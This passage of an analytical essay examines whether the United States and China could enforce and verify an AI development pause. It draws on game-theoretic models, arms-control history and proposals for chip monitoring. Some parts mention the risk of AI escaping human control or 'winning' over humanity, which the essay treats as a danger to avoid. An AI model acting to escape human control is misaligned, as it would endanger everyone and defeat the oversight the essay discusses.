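The dates depend on invented payoffs, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it follows from letting compute grow while the gap stays fixed. An agreement that froze the stock of chips as well as the training of models would remove this cause of the shrinking. States would give up far more under such a freeze, since it would also limit their use of existing AI, and secret improvements in algorithms could still shorten the window.

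In the model, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a rational government with exactly these payoffs, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Few defence ministries would accept that chance of disaster on the grounds that a rational rival should not cheat. To catch 90 per cent of breakouts in time, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

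Gan also treats it as decisive when the follower overtakes a paused leader, which may be too pessimistic. In his simulation, a follower that cheats for all 36 months passes the leader, but the leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, this follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating. Other simplifications favour the pause. Gan assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, that everyone believes their findings, and that inspections reveal no military secrets. He also assumes that the follower always has twelve months to respond if the leader cheats. If growing compute shortens that window too, and twelve months' worth of progress is enough for the leader to win, the pause lasts only until month 12.4.

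The model covers one decision at a time and leaves out renewal and renegotiation, which could make cooperation easier. Even when every condition for a pause holds, racing remains an equilibrium, because both sides will race if each expects the other to.

### Who would punish a violation

In Gan's model, the victim matches the breach and the race resumes, which is the mildest penalty available. Iklé called such responses restorative because they recreate the situation that would have existed without a treaty. He thought they deterred poorly, and summed up the cheat's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The cheat wins if it escapes notice, and otherwise returns to the race it would have had anyway.

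His objection holds for only some cheats. A state that would much rather have a treaty than a race does lose something when the race resumes, as both countries do in Gan's example. But a state that expects to win the race loses little or nothing, so its L is close to zero and no amount of inspection will deter it. Against such a state, Iklé thought that the victims would have to go beyond restoring the balance and leave the cheat worse off than if it had never signed, for instance by a large and lasting military build-up. They would have to be willing to spend more on defence and accept a sharper arms race.

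Economic sanctions can also leave a state that cheats worse off. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) take severe sanctions as a baseline for enforcing AI agreements, though they think enforcement would have to be very strong and perhaps respond even to small violations. They find few concrete proposals for such enforcement. Sanctions have sometimes worked. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said they played an important part in shifting North Korea's position during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. But North Korea was poor and isolated, and it still left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Cutting off trade with China or the United States would hurt every country that joined in, and either could veto UN Security Council sanctions.

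Other states may not join in enforcement. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries showed little interest in Iraq's, because the cheating did not threaten them. A breakout to superintelligence might frighten everyone, but a training run at twice the permitted size probably would not. Roberts also suspects that governments wanting to avoid a quarrel sometimes find it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

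Finke expects great powers to face only minor material penalties for breaking the rules, so their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputation. A bad reputation hurts a state that needs future agreements and trading partners, but it does little to restrain one that expects AI to make it so rich and powerful that it needs neither. Finke notes that it is uncertain whether states with advanced AI would still gain much from trade with those without it. Concern for reputation may therefore be enough to make states follow ordinary rules on AI, but not the rules whose violation would matter most.

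A threat also has to be one the victim would want to carry out. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which states might have to use military force to stop a violator. It suggests that leaders may refuse to commit to this, but that those worried enough about AI to restrain their own companies would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement.

Gan's model shows why that argument works for some penalties and not for others. In his example, a victim that restarts development gets 1.0, while one that keeps waiting gets 0.6, so the threat to restart is believable. If the chance of catastrophe in a race rises above about 53 per cent and everything else stays the same, restarting becomes worse than waiting. The threat then no longer deters the cheat, who knows this. When Gan uses the much higher risks from his simulation, in which an immediate race carries an 80 per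 cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is not believable for the first six months. The pause becomes enforceable only at month 6.1, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and stays enforceable until month 10.4.

A government terrified of AI would therefore struggle to make a believable threat to race. It could more believably threaten penalties that slow the cheating state down, such as sanctions, a halt to chip supplies or sabotage. These carry risks, including war, but they do not require the government to build the AI it fears. The most believable penalty would be one that places little burden on the states imposing it. Finke describes proposals in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop a violator's chips by withholding the keys. No such system exists, and Finke assumes that an agreement would have to do without one.

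### Leaving instead of cheating

A state can escape a rule without cheating, because most arms treaties allow a party to leave after giving notice. Often the party must name "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. The notice period was two years in the Washington Naval Treaty, six months in START, and three months in New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty that has since expired.

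Finke recommends that a cap on training compute let signatories withdraw on four months' notice, a shorter period than in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study he cites. He considers a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the leading signatories. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories would need to be free to respond within that time. If no outsider could reach the frontier, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

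The right to leave a treaty limits what punishment can achieve. A state that leaves lawfully ends up in an open race, but it avoids the extra penalties for breaking the treaty. No treaty with an exit clause can bind a state that has come to prefer the race. But the clause also gives such a state less reason to cheat, since it can announce its departure, which warns its rivals, and race from an even start.

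The warning's usefulness depends on the response window. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls to about four months by month 32 of the pause. If the leader obeyed the treaty until the follower's obligations ended, a follower that secretly resumed development on the day it gave four months' notice could catch up by then. Negotiators could prevent this by releasing every party as soon as one gives notice, so that the leader wouldn't have to wait. But a single announcement would then be enough to restart the race.

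A fixed end date raises a similar difficulty. In the textbook version of the repeated game, a known last round destroys cooperation. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides cheat in it. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fearon gives this argument little practical weight because it fails if the players are even slightly unsure when the game will end. Finke raises the more realistic concern that developers who expect the limits to lapse will spend the final months preparing to race.

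He nevertheless recommends a five-year term with a possible two-year extension, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. By Fearon's reasoning, a short term should make the agreement easier to reach, because each side would gain less by holding out for better terms. But five years is more than three times as long as Gan's baseline pause would last, so the signatories would need cheaper monitoring or stricter controls on compute over time.

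### When defection costs deter

The threat of punishment can restrain a state under these conditions:

- The state expects to lose more than it gains by cheating, once it has weighed each outcome by its probability.
- It prefers mutual restraint to an open race, or its rivals can impose a penalty worse than a race.
- It cares enough about what happens after its exposure. With the payoffs used here, it must value that future at least half as much as the present.
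- Its rivals can detect the violation, agree on what happened and respond before the breakout becomes decisive.
- Its rivals would rather carry out the punishment than let the violation pass, and the state knows this.
- Monitoring costs each side less than the agreement is worth to it, and continues to do so as compute grows.
- A state that leaves lawfully cannot gain a decisive head start during the notice period.

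## Whether a rival's larger gain blocks agreement

A state might refuse a rule that it could enforce and expects to benefit from, because the rule would help its rival more. Joseph Grieco (1988) put this objection at the centre of the realist case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, his reply to Keohane and other institutionalists, who had concentrated on cheating. Even if inspectors can assure a state that its partner is keeping the bargain, the bargain may make the partner stronger, and a stronger partner may become a bully or an enemy.

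Grieco wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between the two payoffs. He thought k was always above zero, but smaller between allies than between long-standing adversaries.

### How concern for the gap changes the calculation

A simpler version of the same idea subtracts r times the rival's payoff from the state's own. (A k of 1 corresponds to an r of 0.5, and r approaches 1 as k grows without limit.) With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, mutual restraint falls from 3 to 3 − 3r and an open race from 1 to 1 − r. A lone cheat still gets 5, because its victim gets nothing. The discount factor needed for restraint, which was (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), becomes

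δ ≥ (2 + 3r)/(4 + r).

| Weight on the rival's payoff (r) | Minimum discount factor (δ) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

If a point for the rival bothers a state half as much as a point of its own pleases it, the state will keep the rule only if it values the next round at least 78 per cent as much as this one. The threshold is 50 per cent for a state that ignores its rival's points. At r = 1, where a rival's point bothers a state as much as its own pleases it, no government that discounts the future at all will keep the rule. Neither side is ahead under mutual restraint or in an open race, so such a government values the two equally, and the threat to resume the race doesn't deter it.

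The treaty in this example treats both sides equally, and r matters only because it makes a successful breach more attractive. An uneven treaty is harder to sustain. If it gives A 2.5 and B 3.5, compared with 1 each in a race, A gains 1.5 and B gains 2.5. A will then reject the treaty whenever r is above 0.6 (1.5/2.5), even if inspection is perfect. Grieco had this kind of refusal in mind.

### Two leading states or many

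Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but found that the effect fades as more states are added. The reason is easiest to see if each pair of equal states has its own agreement and each state compares itself with the average of all the others. When A cheats B, A pulls ahead of B but not of anyone else. When A and B both gain from a deal, both pull ahead of everyone outside it. With n states, the weight that A puts on B's payoff is therefore r/(n − 1) instead of r. Even states that care only about their relative position (r = 1) can then cooperate:

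| Number of equal states | Minimum discount factor when r = 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 0.56 |

Grieco was not persuaded, and in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) disagreed about whether Snidal's assumptions had avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal replied with another proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, this time without the assumptions Grieco disliked.

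The dispute hardly matters for AI, because the field is close to Snidal's worst case. American and Chinese companies are far ahead of everyone else in frontier models, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes. China is some months behind the United States, but neither has nearly as much to worry about from any third competitor. Adding fifty signatories to an AI treaty would not help with this problem unless some of them could compete at the frontier.

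Having only two leading states does make a treaty easier to police. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) that reciprocity becomes harder with many players, because it is harder to identify cheats, to punish them without hurting everyone else, and to find anyone willing to do the punishing. If the only parties are the United States and China, each knows whom to blame and punish. *A Theory of International Co-operation* shows that a self-enforcing agreement can hold two hundred countries together on some problems but not even three on others. The small number of AI powers therefore makes a treaty easier to enforce but harder to agree on, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

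Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), say that the AI competition looks more like a stag hunt, in which the "stag" is partly the prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other's threat. In a stag hunt, a state can prefer mutual restraint even if it somewhat dislikes its rival's success. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 for mutual restraint and 2 for racing alone. With these payoffs, restraint remains the best reply to restraint until r, the weight a state puts on relative gains, exceeds 0.8. With the milder payoffs of 3 and 2, it stops being the best reply once r passes one third. Calling the game a stag hunt therefore does not settle the matter, because restraint also has to be much better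 than a solo lead, and a government confident of controlling its own AI will doubt that it is.

### When an economic gain becomes a military threat

In Grieco's formula, concern about a rival's gains is a fixed preference. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) instead attributes this concern to the constraints states face. The states in its model care only about their own gains, but they worry about a rival's larger gain when the rival could use it to attack them with acceptable losses.

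Imagine a deal that raises A's wealth from 100 to 110 and B's from 100 to 130. If B could then use its advantage to seize 30 from A in a war that costs B 20, it would attack and leave A with 80, so A should refuse the deal. If the war would cost B 40, B would not attack, so A should accept the deal and need not worry about B's larger gain. A's preferences are the same in both cases, and only the cost of war has changed.

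Grieco replied that Powell had left out other reasons to care about relative gains. One plausible reason is that a stronger state can extract concessions without fighting. If China depended on American AI for its medicine and industry, it would have reason to worry even if its nuclear weapons deterred any invasion. Powell's account can cover this case only if "cost of fighting" includes the cost of every kind of pressure.

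Powell gives the better account of the shared dangers of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the United States could lose the race, provoke a nuclear war, or see AI itself win and all humanity lose. If a state always counts a fixed share r of its rival's loss as its own gain, a catastrophe that costs both countries 100 counts as only 100(1 − r). At r = 1, a government would be indifferent between both countries flourishing and both being destroyed, and no government is. In Powell's model, a state fears a rival's gains because the rival might use them to destroy it, so it has no reason to discount an AI disaster merely because its rival would suffer too.

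On this view, the size of America's lead matters less than what the United States could do with it. Revenue from a better chatbot takes years to turn into military power, while an AI that finds flaws in Chinese military networks could become a weapon the same day. Nuclear weapons make it more dangerous to exploit either advantage. If Fearon is right that a careful nuclear power would survive a very advanced rival, relative gains in AI should block fewer agreements than realists expect. But relative gains will block more agreements if many officials come to believe that AI could disarm a nuclear power.

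In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that the United States and China both want to avoid catastrophe and would both share in the largest benefits of AI, but disagree over the distribution of power in outcomes between those extremes. They think Beijing does not yet regard AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival. They fear this will change if Washington uses AI mainly for military supremacy or to stir up dissent in China, and that Beijing might then cut corners on safety or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. Their advice to reassure Beijing follows from Powell's argument. A believable assurance would make the same American lead less alarming, but Patell and Guest showed that such assurances are hard to make believable.

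### Who benefits from freezing a lead

A rule that freezes both countries' models at their present level keeps the leader ahead, but which country it favours depends on how the gap would have changed without it. A freeze helps the United States if China would have caught up, and helps China if it would have fallen further behind. Brundage and Werner expect the gap to close, or at least to matter less, because export controls only delay China and additional computing power brings diminishing returns. An American government that agrees with them should want a freeze soon, while one that expects the controls to widen its lead should wait, as Dulles did. A freeze is harder to agree on when each government expects to gain on the other, because both would then see it as a concession.

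Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice between pausing and racing for a leader and a follower. A pause in their model removes the risk of catastrophe but keeps the lead, so the leader is still likely to build superintelligence first. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which ruins both countries. They measure the harm from such a disaster against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. The loser of a safe race gets nothing in the harshest version. With little uncertainty about the technology and a lead that gives the leader an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause, their formulas yield these figures:

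| | Evenly matched rivals | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both pause | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| Chance of winning if it races while the other pauses | 82% | 97% | 38% |
| Harm from disaster needed for it to match the other's pause | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |

The leader has little to gain from racing, so it will pause if the follower does, even if a disaster would only mean losing the prize. The follower can triple its chance of winning by racing, so it will pause only if a disaster is more than three times as bad as a safe victory is good. If a disaster is twice as bad, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races. Evenly matched rivals facing the same harm could both pause if they trusted each other. A large lead therefore makes a pause that preserves the gap attractive to the leader and much less attractive to the follower.

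Roussel and colleagues argue that opinion is moving towards a pause, citing polls, warnings from scientists and the international AI safety summits. These are weak evidence of how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat. They also assume that a pause removes all risk, which favours pausing. The difference between leader and follower is more robust, because it comes from the follower's larger gain from speeding up.

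American proposals show that the leader wants to keep its lead. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that democracies must lead in AI and should decide "not to make it easier" for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Four months later *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. The two positions are consistent if everyone slows down and the gap remains, but Salib expects China to refuse that bargain. China Books Review's *Before parity* (2026) recommends "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation", arguing that the United States has only a narrow window to shape the rules before China draws level.

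### Evening out the gains

If the terms of a deal are adjustable, states can bargain over unequal gains instead of refusing the deal. In the uneven treaty above, B could transfer half a point to A each round, leaving both with 3. States that care a lot about the gap will accept only transfers close to that figure. At r = 0.8, both sides accept any transfer between 0.28 and 0.72. At r = 0.95, they accept only transfers between 0.45 and 0.55, so a small disagreement about what the treaty is worth to each side could prevent agreement. Such disagreements are likely over AI, since nobody knows how much military or economic value either country would lose under a training cap. Each government also has a reason to exaggerate its losses to get more compensation.

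*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the leader compensates the follower. In this scenario, the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and has built a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if American development continues, and the two agree that the United States will slow down under mostly one-sided monitoring. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a direct share of the economic growth from AI. In the Roussel model, this kind of compensation works by improving the loser's outcome. If the loser of a safe race gets 0.3 instead of nothing, the follower in the table will join a pause once the harm from disaster reaches 2.2 instead of 3.6.

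But compensation can undermine the rule it is meant to support. China would probably most like to receive American chips, but these would also shorten the time it needed to catch up after a breach, which in Gan's model makes a pause harder to sustain. By Powell's reasoning, the best compensation is hard to turn into force. Lower tariffs or medicines developed with AI would therefore be better than chips or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), although over enough years the money gained could also buy chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests considering how much a state would raise its chance of winning the race by defecting first. Compensation that greatly raises that chance is a bad choice, even if it looks fair.

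Matched concessions are another way to balance a deal. In 1922, Japan accepted limits on its battleships and the United States accepted limits on its Pacific fortifications. In an AI agreement, the United States could relax some trade restrictions in return for Chinese limits on data centre construction. Brundage and Werner doubt that the United States can build energy infrastructure as fast as China, so those limits could be quite valuable to Washington. Negotiators would still have to agree on how many gigawatts of data centre capacity China should forgo for each month of its lead that the United States gives up.

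Salib would make refusing a deal worse for China by threatening to throttle trade. This could make even a deal that leaves China in second place look better than no deal. But it could also convince Beijing that the United States will use any advantage to extract concessions, which would give China more reason to worry about who gains most from the treaty.

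## Whether violations can be detected without exposing secrets

In Gan's model, governments can raise the chance of catching a cheat by spending more on monitoring. But inspectors also learn things they did not come to check. A visit that proves a military base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control, more than the fear of cheating itself.

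### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

Arming took about 2.2 per cent of the world's output in 2016. Two rivals would both gain by accepting the balance of power that an arms race would produce and saving the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can remove this fear by letting its rival inspect it, so the question is why states refuse inspections.

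In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. If the watcher expects the other to arm, it can respond with an arms race, sanctions or an attack. Alternatively, the two can make a deal: the first state does not arm, and the watcher offers it better terms in their other disputes. In a "closed" deal, the watcher relies on its own spies and satellites. In an "open" deal, the first state also cooperates with monitoring, for instance by admitting inspectors. An open deal must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

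A hypothetical example shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose spies and satellites catch 20 per cent of violations. Inspections can raise that figure, but every ten extra percentage points reveal secrets that would be worth 1 to the inspecting state in a conflict. That state gains 4 by keeping the deal rather than starting a conflict, so the inspected state can safely allow up to 40 extra points, which brings detection to 60 per cent. If a state gains 10 from undetected cheating and loses 20 if caught, a one-third chance of detection deters it, so a deal is possible. If the gain is 40, deterrence requires a 67 per cent chance, which is more than the inspected state can safely allow. A deal would be possible again if inspections revealed half as much for the same increase in detection.

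If inspection revealed nothing useful to an attacker, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watcher would learn of any violation immediately and be no worse off than if it had never made the deal. But the model assumes that the watcher can respond as quickly under a deal as without one. That may not hold for AI, because a country that has paused its own programme may need time to restart it. In Gan's model, this delay made the pause break down sooner.

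### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to his Special Security Office. That office's job was both to hide the weapons programmes and to guard Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

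Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. That goes too far, because they also report that Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have made that much harder. But they are convincing on the narrower point that a refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of guilt when the inspectors' government is an enemy, and that point matters for AI.

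Between the world wars, Britain feared that arms inspections would reveal its military weakness. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the naval treaties did not need inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces did need them, because conscripts could return from civilian life and factories could switch from airliners to bombers. The Allies' supervision of German disarmament had shown that inspectors could tell civilian from military activity. But Britain's stocks of war material were dangerously low, and ministers feared that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing British promises to defend it against Germany.

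A 1951 CIA report observed that more thorough inspections would catch more Soviet concealment but also expose more American secrets. Talks on an arms freeze failed in 1964, but the similar talks that led to SALT I succeeded after satellites had become good enough to check compliance. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to track from space, and the United States at first proposed inspecting any related site at any time. American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections, which included using a sensor to check whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

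The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the world over the past two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how much arming the inspection problem caused. Coe and Vaynman infer only that the problem is common enough to explain a substantial portion of failures. Because they chose cases in which officials discussed inspection at length, their evidence shows more clearly that the problem can block a treaty than how often it does.

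### Why AI looks like a bad candidate

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies to see which kinds states had managed to limit. They asked how easily outsiders can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how many other activities depend on it.

| | Few other uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or restricted inspection |
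| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in what they call a "dead zone". A model that plans deliveries and one that plans air strikes may look alike from outside, so inspectors would need access to their inner workings to tell them apart. But AI will be part of so many other systems that this access could expose military forces and commercial products the treaty did not cover. They conclude that efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges".

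Software is also hard to count. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A treaty limit of ten advanced models per side would therefore be much harder to check than a limit of ten missiles.

These are good reasons to doubt a ban on military AI that leaves civilian AI alone, but they count for less against a rule that treats both alike. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles. Inspectors would not have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the economy would have suffered. A cap on training compute is a milder rule of this kind. Inspectors would need to know how much computing a training run used, but not what the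 model was for, and countries would give up some civilian benefits to make the rule easier to check.

### What inspectors could count

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies supply most of their memory. China's domestic chip industry makes production harder to monitor, but Scher and colleagues still consider monitoring feasible.

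Chips already in use are harder to account for. Under the draft, any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Each country's police and tax authorities could use sales records to find the chips, while foreign intelligence agencies could look for buildings that use an unusual amount of electricity.

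The table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of what agencies could find with the time each data centre would need to reach two possible limits. The times are based on the same assumptions about chip speed as the draft.

| Size, in H100-equivalents | Can agencies find it? | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
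| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Perhaps not | 4 months | 32 years |

A cap of 10^26 FLOP would be fairly easy to police, because breaking it within a year would take a data centre so large that agencies could probably find it. The draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to police, since a data centre with 1,000 chips could break it in less than two weeks. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. A small violation would not give the violator a decisive lead today, because developers have already trained many models above the cap, but it could once algorithms improve further.

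If one side suspected a hidden data centre, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the draft requires the agreement's executive council to approve each inspection by consensus, and the council would at first consist of only the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to guess whether the aim was to hide a violation or protect a legitimate secret, as in Iraq.

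Checking the draft's restrictions on AI research would be harder still. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Inspectors could interview them and track where they work, and governments could protect whistleblowers. These methods might reveal a large secret programme, but they might miss a few people working on a new algorithm, who need little equipment. The research restrictions therefore fall in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. Without them, the cap on training would gradually stop working.

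### Showing what the chips are doing

A satellite can find a data centre but can't show what the machines inside it are doing. An American official said much the same of nuclear plants in 1967, before the nuclear non-proliferation treaty introduced widespread inspections. Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted those inspections partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Inspecting a data centre could reveal more, because it may hold bank records, company secrets and military data.

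Inspectors on site could already learn a good deal by installing cameras, measuring power use and network traffic, and rerunning some of the operator's declared computations to see whether the results matched. With 2025 methods, training a model required much more communication between chips than using a finished one, so slower connections could prevent large-scale training while still allowing use. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Shutting down the chips is the surest method available now, but the country would lose everything they were producing.

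The draft goes much further for medium-sized training runs, between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Developers would have to disclose all their training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve the run in writing. The agreement's technical body could also ask for copies of the model, and it would have to pass everything it received to both governments. Read literally, the draft would give each government copies of some of the other country's models. These models would be smaller than today's best, which limits the damage, but their code could still reveal ideas that work at a larger scale.

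*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes something closer to the sensor in the missile treaty. A security processor, sealed in with each AI chip, would certify particular facts about the chip's work, such as that a training run had stayed below the limit, without revealing the data or the model. Each government would have to trust the device. Rivals could design it together, or each could supply its own processor, with the device working only if both processors agreed. Testers would also examine a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one in every thousand would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of them.

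Devices like this could report violations almost immediately, leaving a cheating government little time to build a lead. Suppose a government values winning an AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and cheating first would give it a 75 per cent chance of winning. The paper calculates that a perceived risk of catastrophe of about 10 per cent could be enough to keep that government in the agreement. The result is sensitive to both the value of winning and the chance of it. If defeat and catastrophe are each worth nothing, only a risk above 30 per cent would deter a government with a 95 per cent chance of winning. If the chance of winning stayed at 75 per cent but the government valued victory at four times the present balance, it would accept a risk of up to 67 per cent.

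Engineers could also make the chips block forbidden work, but the paper expects agreements to be more stable if the chips only report what they are doing. A state that secretly overcame a block could race ahead while its rival was still trying to free its own chips. With reporting alone, the rival could resume work at once. This would not hold if a cheat could win within hours, which the paper considered implausible in 2025. The argument applies only to chips that carry the device, so it does not cover the violation governments fear most, a hidden data centre full of older chips.

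None of this hardware is ready for use between rivals. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a hostile state would take two to five years to develop, though less secure ones might be available within months. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* still said the field needed to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

### Whether a human gave the order

These methods would do little to verify that only humans can launch nuclear weapons, since a missile looks the same in flight whoever ordered its launch. To prove compliance, a government would have to show its rival who can give a launch order and how the order travels, which could help the rival disrupt the order. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, an open deal is almost impossible. A closed deal can work if neither side is much tempted to cheat, which may be true as long as commanders distrust machines.

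Checks on autonomous weapons are only slightly more promising. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers whether chips inside drones could certify that a human takes part in decisions, and calls the idea "quite speculative". Engineers would have to turn "a human decides" into a rule that a chip can check, and then prove to a rival, without revealing how the weapon works, that it follows the rule. It is hard to make a chip that can detect whether it is controlling a drone, and harder to make one that can detect whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs.

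Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless think that states should regulate behaviour rather than capabilities when a technology falls in the dead zone. A state can tell that a cyberattack has shut down a hospital without inspecting source code. They acknowledge that states can then respond only after the damage is done. Their advice suits attacks that have visible effects and that the victim can survive, but not nuclear launch, where a response would come too late and nobody could tell from the effects whether a machine had made the decision.

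### What Washington and Beijing would have to reveal

Chatham House, a London think tank, says China "cannot accept" verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It offers no evidence for this, though the claim is plausible. It explains American reluctance differently, saying the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home. American officials could refuse limits for that reason without objecting to inspection.

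If Chatham House is right, the draft's rules on declared training runs are unacceptable to China as written. But the objection does not obviously extend to counting chips, measuring a building's power use or accepting a device that certifies only that a run stayed below a limit. Negotiators could start with those measures to find out what China would tolerate.

The two countries would also risk exposing different secrets. Inspectors learn more in a closed society because outsiders know less about it. Coe and Vaynman found that this was one reason the United States favoured inspections during the Cold War while the Soviet Union resisted them. In AI, however, the United States is ahead, so Chinese inspectors would gain more from seeing how American laboratories train their models. American companies also have commercial reasons to keep them out, and both governments may want to exclude inspectors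 from military data centres. The draft would allow lighter and more automated checks at sensitive sites, which protects secrets but gives less assurance where suspicion is likely to be greatest.

A neutral inspectorate could help if it told each side only whether the other was complying. Both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and free of the rival's spies, and the experience in Iraq would make that harder.

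Governments sometimes change their minds about inspection. Soviet leaders dropped their long-standing opposition in the mid-1980s after concluding that their generals were using secrecy more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues more generally that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

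### How delay makes checking harder

*The Closing Window* describes how the methods could stop working before governments are ready to accept them. Its author, Peter Barnett, also helped write the draft agreement, so the paper is not an independent assessment of that plan. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing, and smuggled chips often leave no reliable records. If factories in more countries could make advanced chips, inspectors would have more places to watch. Better techniques for training across separate sites would also make the size of any single data centre less informative.

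A dangerous model would be harder to control once it had been trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it. Inspectors would then have to monitor far smaller groups of chips and examine what people were using them for. Scher and colleagues judged in their draft that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of speeding up AI research very much, so inspectors could largely ignore their use. The problem is closer now because AI systems do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, and interviews with human researchers would miss that work.

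Barnett considers a state's refusal to allow inspections reversible, because a later government can accept them. Secret stockpiling of chips would be difficult to undo, and the spread of better algorithms or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo.

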